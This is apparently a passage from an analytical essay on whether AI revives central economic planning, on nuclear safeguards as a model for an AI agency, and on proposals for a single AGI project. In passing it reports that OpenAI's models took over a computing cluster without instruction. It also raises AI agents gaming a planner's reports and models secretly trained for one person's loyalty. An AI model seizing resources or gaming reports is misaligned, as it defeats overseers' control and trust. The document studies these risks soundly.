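Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, although most of the company objected and Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want it partly because it existed. An AI model trained on everything consumers had said and bought before 1979 might have predicted demand better than the surveys did, but Sony could only learn the actual demand by selling some.

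AI does make it easier to try things. Models can already run research experiments and learn from the results, and in the trial that IFP described they did so faster than two human researchers. In that trial, the models could check their score repeatedly. A new consumer product has no score until people can buy it, and a new way of organizing a hospital may not have one for years. A planner with AI could still run such trials, as Barone expected his ministry to do, and perhaps many more than firms do now.

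Disagreement would be harder for a planner to reproduce. Morita could go ahead because nobody outside Sony had to approve, and if Sony's other managers had stopped him, another company could have made the same bet. A planner that relies on one model, or on many copies of it, may reject the same odd idea everywhere for the same reason. It could fund some projects that its model rates poorly, but it would need a rule for choosing them and for deciding when to stop funding them.

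Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, object that Austrian-school economists treat advances in computing as irrelevant by definition, and argue that such advances affect whether planning is feasible. They are right that the Austrian argument should depend on evidence. If a planner's AI regularly predicted which new products would succeed before anyone sold them, the discovery argument would be much weaker, but nobody has shown this yet. The argument still gives a reason to keep several AI laboratories independent, even if machines do most of the research at each one.

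### Planning for an economy full of AI agents

A planner with powerful AI would also have to predict an economy in which everybody else has it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves raise the possibility of a "red queen" scenario, in which AI multiplies the situations that someone has to consider. The name comes from the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

The paper's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI lets headquarters process 10 units instead of 2, but new AI-run businesses increase the number of units from 10 to 50. With α still at 0.5, the threshold for λ falls only from 8.1 to 7.6. It would have fallen to 1.6 if the number of units had stayed at 10. Whether capacity will grow faster than the economy's complexity is an empirical question outside the model.

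AI agents would also adapt to the planner's rules. If factories that report shortages get extra steel, an agent working for a factory can search for the most profitable report and change it whenever the rule changes. Soviet managers needed years of experience to get good at this. A regulator of AI companies should expect them to do the same, since they have the best agents.

Henry Farrell and Shalizi doubt that large models are agents in any such sense. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making, and compare them to markets and bureaucracies, which also organize relations among people. The comparison helps in thinking about planning because it suggests that AI will change markets and ministries at the same time, rather than replace both as an outside mind. But it fits poorly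 with the July attack, in which OpenAI's models took over a computing cluster that nobody had told them to take.

### Prices and motives

Sandbu thinks AI could collect prices from enormous numbers of transactions and infer what people want and what things cost to make. Pirrong replies that if AI allocated resources, those transactions would not take place, so there would be no prices to collect. This is a strong objection to a plan that abolishes markets altogether, and better models would not weaken it.

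A planner could avoid it by asking for bids, as Google did. Pirrong himself points to electricity, where the organizations that run many American power grids hold central auctions that resemble Lange's scheme. Generators offer power at a price, buyers bid for it, and a computer selects which plants should run. Prices differ by place and change every hour, or sometimes every five minutes. A central computer already allocates a complicated product, but the generators buy their fuel and turbines in ordinary markets, so they know their costs before they make an offer.

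Lynne Kiesling, an economist who studies electricity markets, argues in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that machines cannot do economic calculation for us. That question is worth separating from whether AI could do a planner's work. An AI agent that runs a shop calculates in Mises's sense whenever it compares the price of stock with what customers will pay. If agents become good at this, machines will be doing economic calculation, but they will be using market prices, so their success would be little evidence of what a planner without those prices could do.

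Pirrong's point about private information also remains valid. Employees know much that their employers do not, and firms design accounts and pay schemes partly to get employees to reveal it. If companies struggle to get accurate information from their own staff, a national planner will too. AI could help by checking reports against sensor readings and other records, but it can do little where the only evidence is what someone chooses to say.

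The planner's motives matter too. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI could do all the computing and data collection that markets do. He still considers the case for "AI socialism" superficial, because it ignores the danger of concentrated power. He argues that Stalin caused the famine in Ukraine by taking as much grain as he could, not by miscalculating. Stalin had enough information to do this, and better data would have made him more effective at it.

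Acemoglu also applies the argument to AI companies. A few large firms are centralizing information, and much of humanity may come to rely on the same AI model. He concludes that anyone who values decentralization for Hayek's reasons may now have to support regulation to preserve it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share this worry and note that companies with concentrated economic power may also gain political influence. Their economic model can show when central ownership would raise a chain's earnings, but it leaves out what the owner might do with the power.

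### An attempt at a proof

Martinelli (2024) suggests in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that AI could reopen the debate, because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) have begun work that might supply such an argument. They translate Mises's theory of human action into formal logic, with axioms about time, people, their actions, their goals and the things they use.

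From these axioms they prove several of Mises's claims about individuals, such as that choosing one goal means giving up another and that each extra hour of work takes up a more valuable hour of leisure. Some proofs need premises that Mises left unstated. To prove that each additional unit of a good serves a less urgent purpose, they have to add five assumptions, including that the units are interchangeable. A computer has checked the main proofs and confirmed that the basic axioms do not contradict one another.

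None of these theorems is about central planning. Komendarczyk and colleagues only sketch two results on calculation, which they leave for future work.

One proposed result would show that nobody can state what is best for society in a language without prices. If two people have the same options, resources and preferences, swapping them doesn't change which statements in the language are true. The proposed conclusion is that no statement in it can pick out the socially best allocation, and that adding prices makes such a statement possible. The result would depend heavily on what the language leaves out. A planner could instead add votes, or a rule about who is in greatest need. The sketch also doesn't require the added prices to come from trade, so Lange's official prices might work.

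The other result would show that the planner's problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every economy and every target, whether some feasible allocation reaches the target. Once the axioms also cover production, they would allow economies that imitate any computer program. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, so none could tell for every economy whether it can reach its target.

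A completed proof would still have little bearing on a real planner. Programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, although no method works for all programs, and a planner similarly deals with only one economy. For a finite list of goods and a fixed number of years, a computer could in principle check every possible plan, however long that took. The proof would also apply to any algorithm, whether a ministry or a group of competing firms ran it, so it would not favour markets. Komendarczyk and colleagues do not present these results as replacing the arguments of Mises and Hayek.

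### A simulation that the planner won

In June 2026, Fernández Salguero used a simulation to compare planning with markets, since the two can't be tested in the same country under identical conditions. Each simulated world had 150 industries, 10 regions and 140 firms. The planner observed demand with some error, solved Leontief's equations and served essential industries first. In the market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten periods in response to shortages. A third system, the "meta-market", added stronger arbitrage and hedging. A program scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption, pollution and lack of innovation.

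| | Planner | Meta-market | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 10 main worlds | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Average loss, 5 test worlds | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Essential needs unmet in a fuel crisis | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The planner won in every world, and it kept winning when a search program looked for conditions that would defeat it. Fernández Salguero nevertheless warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better, because several features of the design favoured the planner:

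- The planner used the table of what each industry needs from the others, while the firms did not.
- In a typical world, about 41% of industries had no firm at all. With 140 firms and 150 industries, at least ten always had to go without.
- The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero instead of measuring them.
- Most of the test worlds were of the same types as the main ones.

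The missing firms alone could account for much of the market's poor score, since a market cannot supply a good that nobody makes. The simulation also left out discovery, because neither the planner nor the firms could invent a product or find a cheaper way to make one. It treated innovation as one of the penalties, and the size of that penalty depended on how hard the program attacked the system.

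A separate experiment tested whether exaggerating a report would help those who did it. Those who exaggerated ended up 0.67 points worse off on average, but they faced penalties that the program had set in advance, and they could exaggerate only in the way it allowed. Fernández Salguero does not claim that the rule would make honesty the best strategy for people who could choose their own lies or agree on them with others.

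## International control of nuclear material

After the Second World War, governments considered two ways of controlling nuclear technology. One was an international authority that would own and run the dangerous plants, and it would have faced many of the problems that Mises and Hayek described. Governments instead adopted a system that leaves the plants to states and has inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for the material inside, which takes far less knowledge. Advocates of international AI rules have borrowed from both approaches.

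### An authority that owns the plants

In 1946 a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power corporation, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for a US government committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium ore and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe.

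The consultants had considered leaving the plants to states, subject to inspection, but concluded that this could not work while nations were rivals. If any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to determine the purpose of every mine. If only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a "red light" whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it.

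The consultants also doubted that a pure police force would know enough. They thought it would struggle to attract good scientists and soon fail to recognise new dangers. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium for bombs were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but the consultants correctly warned that this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later made much smaller plants possible. To address the lack of knowledge, the consultants proposed that the Authority do its own research and development.

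This would have given the Authority many of a planner's decisions. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would have to settle what to pay for the ore it took over, what to charge for electricity and which countries should get reactors first. The consultants put security before cost in wanting to spread the dangerous plants around the world, so that no country could gain a lead by seizing those on its territory. For the safe reactors they suggested competitive bids. Countries without much coal would bid more than those with plenty, up to the cost of their next best source of power. The bids would have shown the Authority what a reactor was worth to each country, but not whether it was making plutonium in the cheapest way, because it would have had no rival whose costs it could compare with its own.

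The Authority also had to know which activities were safe. The consultants counted reactors as safe if their fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with isotopes (variants of the same element) that made it unsuitable for bombs. Dilution works for uranium, but in its safeguards glossary the IAEA counts almost every mixture of plutonium isotopes as material for direct use in a weapon. The consultants knew that new knowledge might move the line between safe and dangerous activities, and they expected redrawing it to be difficult.

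Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with an added provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and it was never adopted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The explanations it reports for the plan's failure include Cold War tensions, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. None of these concerns how well the Authority could have run its plants, so the failure is not evidence for Mises or Hayek.

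### How safeguards work

The IAEA dates from 1957, and its role grew with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they let the agency check all their nuclear material in peaceful use. They still decide for themselves which reactors to build. The checks, known as safeguards, work roughly like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear plants and material, and sends the agency the design of each plant.
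2. Each plant regularly lists its material by type, quantity, form and location.
3. The agency draws up a material balance, which compares what the plant should have with what it has counted.
4. Inspectors visit to check the records, measure some of the material and take samples.
5. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storage areas help show whether anyone has moved anything.

The material balance is simple arithmetic:

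material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 220 kg left. If staff measure only 214 kg, 6 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be measurement error rather than theft, because nobody can measure powders and solutions exactly. If the combined measurement error (the standard deviation) is 3 kg, a gap that large will appear by chance in about one year out of 40. A plant that handles ten times as much with the same relative precision will have an error of 30 kg. Somebody could remove enough plutonium for a bomb without leaving a clear trace in the balance, so at such a plant the agency has to rely more on seals, cameras and visits.

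The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
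|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The detection time is the longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. Under the agency's rules, as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it should roughly match the conversion time, although the agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared work. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal far more often than fresh fuel for an ordinary power station.

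An inspector needs to know how much nuclear material there is, what form it is in and where it is. She does not need to know what it is worth, whether a reactor was a good investment, or whether its owner should reuse the plutonium in the spent fuel or bury it.

The plant's owner holds this information and may have reason to lie about it. The agency's glossary lists the usual methods: falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left. Inspectors can detect dummy fuel because it gives off the wrong radiation, and borrowed material because it is missing from the plant that lent it. Gosplan had no similar way to check a factory's claim about how much steel it needed, because inspectors cannot physically measure a need.

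### What the accounts left out

A material balance can show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. Iraq, a member of the NPT, ran a secret programme to enrich uranium in buildings and at sites it had not declared, while the IAEA was inspecting the material it had declared. Inspectors discovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

In 1993 the IAEA began a review of its methods, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, its trade in raw uranium and its nuclear work that involves no nuclear material, and it gives inspectors access to more places. The IAEA reported that 136 states had brought such a protocol into force by about 2021 and that its funding had not kept pace with demand. The protocol gave inspectors many more facts to collect but still did not require them to judge how a country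 should use its uranium.

Inspectors caught a false declaration in North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The government refused them access to two suspected waste sites, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. In its report on 2019, the IAEA (2020) could report only that it was monitoring developments there and improving its readiness to verify the programme.

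Iran is the latest case. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, said it had to withdraw its inspectors. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, they had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months (Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). During the bombing of Iran in June 2025, Brundage observed in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about the country, but it was being bombed anyway. North Korea and Iran seem to deserve more attention than Iraq from anyone designing an authority for AI, because better information would not have solved either problem.

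### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit some suspicious sites. They had asked for 12 to 20 visits a year, and the Soviets had offered two or three. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, complained that he had reduced the American request to between eight and ten without a matching concession from the Soviets. Nikita Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean denied it, but the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that he had made his offer in informal conversations without an interpreter.

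In February 1963 the Americans reduced their demand to seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviets still would accept no more than three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a seismologist.

The choice between three and seven inspections a year might have mattered little, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismographs leave 70 events a year that could be earthquakes or tests, one of them is a test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 4% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 10% chance. If better instruments reduced the doubtful events to 14, three visits would have a 21% chance, better than seven visits with the old instruments. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* noted in March 1963 that advances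 in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

Khrushchev also objected that more than three visits would amount to spying. Kennedy admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from near a secret defence site, and he offered to accept any reasonable precaution while inspectors were travelling. That July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three visits, and within two weeks the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no inspections on Soviet soil. In August, American officials began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

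The test ban talks raised a problem beyond the false messages that Hurwicz studied. A government with nothing to hide about its tests might still refuse an inspector who could see other things on the way. Similarly, an evaluator who can confirm what an AI training run is for may also learn how the company trains its models. Daley adds that better AI analysis makes this worse, because the same records that reveal a violation will also reveal more secrets.

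### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), who report these proposals in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, thought the two fields were too different for this to work. The idea was still current in September 2026, when AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* shortly before world leaders met at the United Nations.

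*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) offers one of the more detailed designs. National regulators would supervise frontier training runs, and an international agency would check the regulators. Countries without a certified regulator could not import the most advanced chips. A separate agreement among states would enforce the import rule, at first through a registry of individually numbered chips and later with random audits as well.

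Chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways, since both are expensive, countable and hard to make. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects rather than a powder. A count of the chips in a data centre should therefore match its records exactly, with no measurement error to hide a theft.

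For chips, however, the balance would be much less informative. To make a bomb from the plutonium in a civilian plant, somebody has to remove it from its declared place and use, which seals and cameras can detect. A chip can run a forbidden training job without leaving its rack, so the agency would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Inspectors also cannot find hidden chips by searching for traces of radiation, a difference that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes.

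A trained model is even harder to account for. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's stock falls by 8 kg, but a developer whose model weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are copied still has the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Controlling chips would limit who could train such a model or run it on a large scale, but no inventory could show how many copies existed.

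Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous today as they were in 1946, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, an agency that began with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to cover the same ability. Many more companies could afford a run of that size. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if methods improved greatly or if developers could spread training over many sites.

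Mistakes would also do more harm. Few people need separated plutonium, so strict rules on it inconvenience almost nobody. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology, and an agency that wrongly stopped a large workload might be stopping medical research. To avoid this, the agency would have to judge what a model could do. Uppsala University (2026) describes the change as a move from checking whether a substance is present to judging whether a capability is dangerous. Inspectors would need the kind of expertise that Lilienthal's consultants thought a police agency could not attract. The same source puts annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, and at $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI.

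Some of the agency's tools would transfer to AI more easily than others. Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of them in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. She rated a shared database of public information about AI as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rated compulsory inventories of data centre hardware low, but only because no body yet has the power to demand them. Grossi told RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that nobody could understand what was happening in Russia, China and the United States well enough to govern it all, and that he preferred to work with leading developers on certain minimum guarantees.

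Membership may be a bigger obstacle than any of the technical differences. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The NPT does not oblige such countries to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that they volunteer some facilities for safeguards and may later withdraw material from them. An IAEA for AI that covered frontier development would have to begin with these two countries, whose nuclear facilities the IAEA inspects only with their consent. Belfield's main incentive for joining, a threat to withhold chips, would have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

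## A single government or international AI project

The Baruch Plan would have given one international body ownership of every dangerous nuclear plant. Proposals for a single AI project are closer to that plan than to the inspections that governments adopted instead, because the project would direct the research itself. Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

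### Who would choose the research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay in private hands and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. Aschenbrenner insists on a clear chain of command but does not say who in it would choose between research programmes, and he says hardly anyone has thought about how to make such a project competent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has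 formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

*An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organization Forethought, proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. They would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ operations on their territory unless the project approved them. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide everyday questions alone. Choosing the contractor would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other founders would have only 15% of the votes between them, so replacing a contractor that had chosen the wrong method could require almost all of them to vote with the United States, unless countries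 that joined later also voted for the change.

The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership for countries that have good researchers and some data centres but cannot afford a frontier laboratory alone. It projects that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028. These middle powers would pool their chips and data and recruit back researchers who now work abroad. Because the partnership could not match American spending, it would bet on new methods instead of scale, funding many small exploratory efforts and a few large, varied ones.

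The 2026 proposals to nationalize AI laboratories would affect research in very different ways. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders proposed a one-time tax that the companies would pay in shares. The public would get half of each company, with voting rights and equal representation on its board. The bill he introduced in June covers AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) favours public ownership of more than half. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would take the companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

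In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two companies only if investors give up on them. They would then split each company in two, turning its research into something like a national laboratory and its data centres into something like a public water or power utility.

| Proposal | Who would choose research directions | Rivals that would remain |
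|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Unclear, within a government-led consortium | Foreign projects, chiefly China's |
| Intelsat for AGI | The contractor, under a US-led board | Projects in non-member countries |
| Oxford blueprint | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states | American and Chinese laboratories |
| Schneier and Sanders | Public managers, overseen by Congress | Any private laboratory still in business |
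| Senator Sanders's bill | Company managers, with the government holding half the votes | All the present ones, with a common half-owner |

The Oxford blueprint would add another frontier laboratory, so the discovery argument counts in its favour. The senator's bill is harder to classify. It would keep the companies separate, but a fund that owned half of each would gain nothing when one took customers from another, so the fund's board members might see little reason to encourage rivalry.

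### Choosing among unproven methods

The discovery argument applies most strongly to a single project, but its strength depends on how the project chooses among unproven methods. Suppose ten methods look promising, only one will work, and a good research director has a 30% chance of choosing it. A project whose director backs one method then has a 30% chance of success. If five laboratories choose independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

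But a single project could also have five teams and let each choose its own method, which would give the same 83% chance that at least one succeeds. A director who funded five different methods might do better still, since no two teams would duplicate each other. And if five private laboratories hire from the same small group of people and copy one another's successes, the chance that at least one succeeds falls back towards 30%. Schneier and Sanders describe the best models as basically commodities that behave much alike. If they are right, the present laboratories are trying fewer independent approaches than there are laboratories.

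A single project would struggle to keep its teams independent. Whoever divides the chips will be under pressure to move them to the method that looks best that month. A researcher whose idea the director rejects has nowhere else to take it. Team leaders also know more about their own progress than the director does, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. Private laboratories have these problems too, as in OpenAI's disputes over compute, but their managers can at least see what a rival has achieved with a different method.

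Adam Thierer made the argument in its traditional form in a June 2026 article for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He predicts that officials would decide "which technical solutions get developed", and notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. As an example of political owners refusing to close something down, he cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Such refusals are a real worry for research, where most attempts fail and someone has to stop them. However, Thierer makes the same case against equity stakes as against outright ownership, although a government stake need not reduce the number of attempts. He also credits the internet to entrepreneurs who were free to experiment, but its forerunner, ARPANET, was a government project.

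In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) contrasts the centrally controlled research at Zelenograd with the decentralized experiments of Silicon Valley. He argues that planners can run standardized operations but flounder when nobody knows where a technology is going. The contrast is weak evidence about a single AI project, because Zelenograd lacked much more than competitors. It worked inside an economy without meaningful prices, whereas an American AI project could hire in an open labour market and buy its chips from Nvidia.

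Frey's comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128, a more hierarchical cluster of technology firms around Boston, is more relevant because both were in the same national economy. Silicon Valley did better, but hierarchy may not be the main reason, because California refused to enforce noncompete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, while Massachusetts enforced them. Route 128 also had many firms, so its decline is weak evidence about the difference between one laboratory and five. Frey's AI example is out of date. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored about 5% on ARC, a reasoning test, where leaner methods scored above 20%. Language models have improved enormously since then, partly because developers found new ways to train them to reason, which is at least consistent with his view that exploration matters more than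 scale.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalization in a March 2026 column for The Free Press, mainly because he doubts governments' ability to do the work, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He points out that private companies built the strongest models even in China, that governments have a poor record with advanced software, and that the best researchers earn tens of millions of dollars. Pay is a serious problem for Schneier and Sanders, who want salaries in line with the civil service, but less so for Aschenbrenner, whose researchers could go on working for contractors. The companies' success is weaker evidence against a government project than it seems, because no national government publicly runs a frontier project, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), so they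 have had no state competitor to beat.

### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Cowen accepts that top-down control built the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project is also the best evidence that a single project need not bet everything on one method. Its managers did not know which way of making bomb material would work, so they pursued several at once. At Oak Ridge they built plants that enriched uranium by three processes, and at Hanford they built reactors to make plutonium. They eventually had enough of both materials for bombs.

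They had dropped another process, the gas centrifuge, in 1942. It took people in other countries, in later decades, to develop it into a much cheaper way to enrich uranium than the methods the project kept. The managers may still have been right to drop it, because the early machines were unreliable and they needed a bomb quickly. But the example shows that even a project with a vast budget and several parallel routes can abandon the method that eventually replaces the others.

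The project's slow start is less encouraging for advocates of central control, as Aschenbrenner himself recounts. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government set up a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought official sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Britain's separate judgement was valuable because the American committee had not reached the same conclusion itself.

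A bomb, like a Soviet rocket, was also an easier goal to manage than AGI, because a test could show whether it worked. A high score on an AI benchmark does not establish that a model will be useful or safe, and a project that chose the wrong benchmarks could steadily raise its scores without improving either.

Rivalry also costs money. Schneier and Sanders complain of "perpetually dueling training runs" that developers make to impress investors. At the blueprint's projected price of $6.6 billion, five such runs would cost $33 billion, and a single project that made only one could spend the other $26.4 billion on different experiments or save it. Pooling resources could also help discovery, because some methods may work only at a scale that no single laboratory can afford. Some duplication is useful, though, because laboratories that train similar models by somewhat different methods can learn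 from each other's mistakes.

### A project for safety or security

Thierer and Cowen mostly argue that a single project would be slow, but many supporters want one for reasons other than speed. Aschenbrenner thinks private laboratories cannot stop Chinese spies from copying their models, and that only a government can vet the researchers and protect the data centres well enough. He also wants the leading country to be able to "spend some of our lead", for example by delaying a training run for three months if safety tests look ambiguous. Rival companies would find this hard without an agreement. Forethought likewise values a temporary monopoly because it would give the developer time to slow down. For people who want capabilities to advance more slowly, a lower rate of discovery is not an objection to a single project.

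Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up once AI is rapidly improving itself. Bostrom similarly compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement rather than regulatory codes. If they are right, the general rules, known in advance, that Hayek preferred would be of little use in the most dangerous period. But relying on the judgement of a few people also increases the damage from a bad decision, and Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would make these decisions well.

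Safety research needs discovery too. Nobody has proved a method for keeping a system much more capable than people under control, so the calculation about ten promising methods also applies here, and a wrong choice could do far more harm. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that competition can produce "races to the top", in which developers examine their competitors' systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose these incentives. However, Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate how strong they are, and competition also tempts developers to release models before they finish checking them.

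A single project could employ several safety teams with different ideas, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once, but the teams would still share an employer. A team that reported a serious flaw would delay its own colleagues, whereas a rival company would gain by announcing it. This matters more for safety than for capabilities, because poor performance shows up in test scores, while a model with a hidden fault may pass every test its developer has thought of. Outside researchers could help only if they had access to the models, which the project's security rules would tend to prevent.

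Centralizing less of AI development could allow more approaches to continue. An essay in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Other developers could then keep working on the helpful ones. The essay leaves open whether this is technically possible. It may not be, since a model that writes software well can probably also help to build its successor.

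### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. They expect a single project to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still compete and regulation could also reduce racing among separate companies.

A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling Western chips might lengthen it, which would leave more room for caution, since a country that is 12 months ahead can stop for six months and remain ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own efforts, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and reduced innovation could also shorten the lead. And a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even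 if its lead gave it time to do so.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so it might face earlier and more determined attacks. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson also see no reason in principle why the US government could not help protect several companies, although they say they are not security experts.

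They are more definite about power. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, which could make a coup easier. For example, someone might secretly train its models to be loyal to one person, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but the project could abandon those rules more easily than a company could ignore its competitors, since the company might not survive. Cowen raises a related concern in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), where he wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

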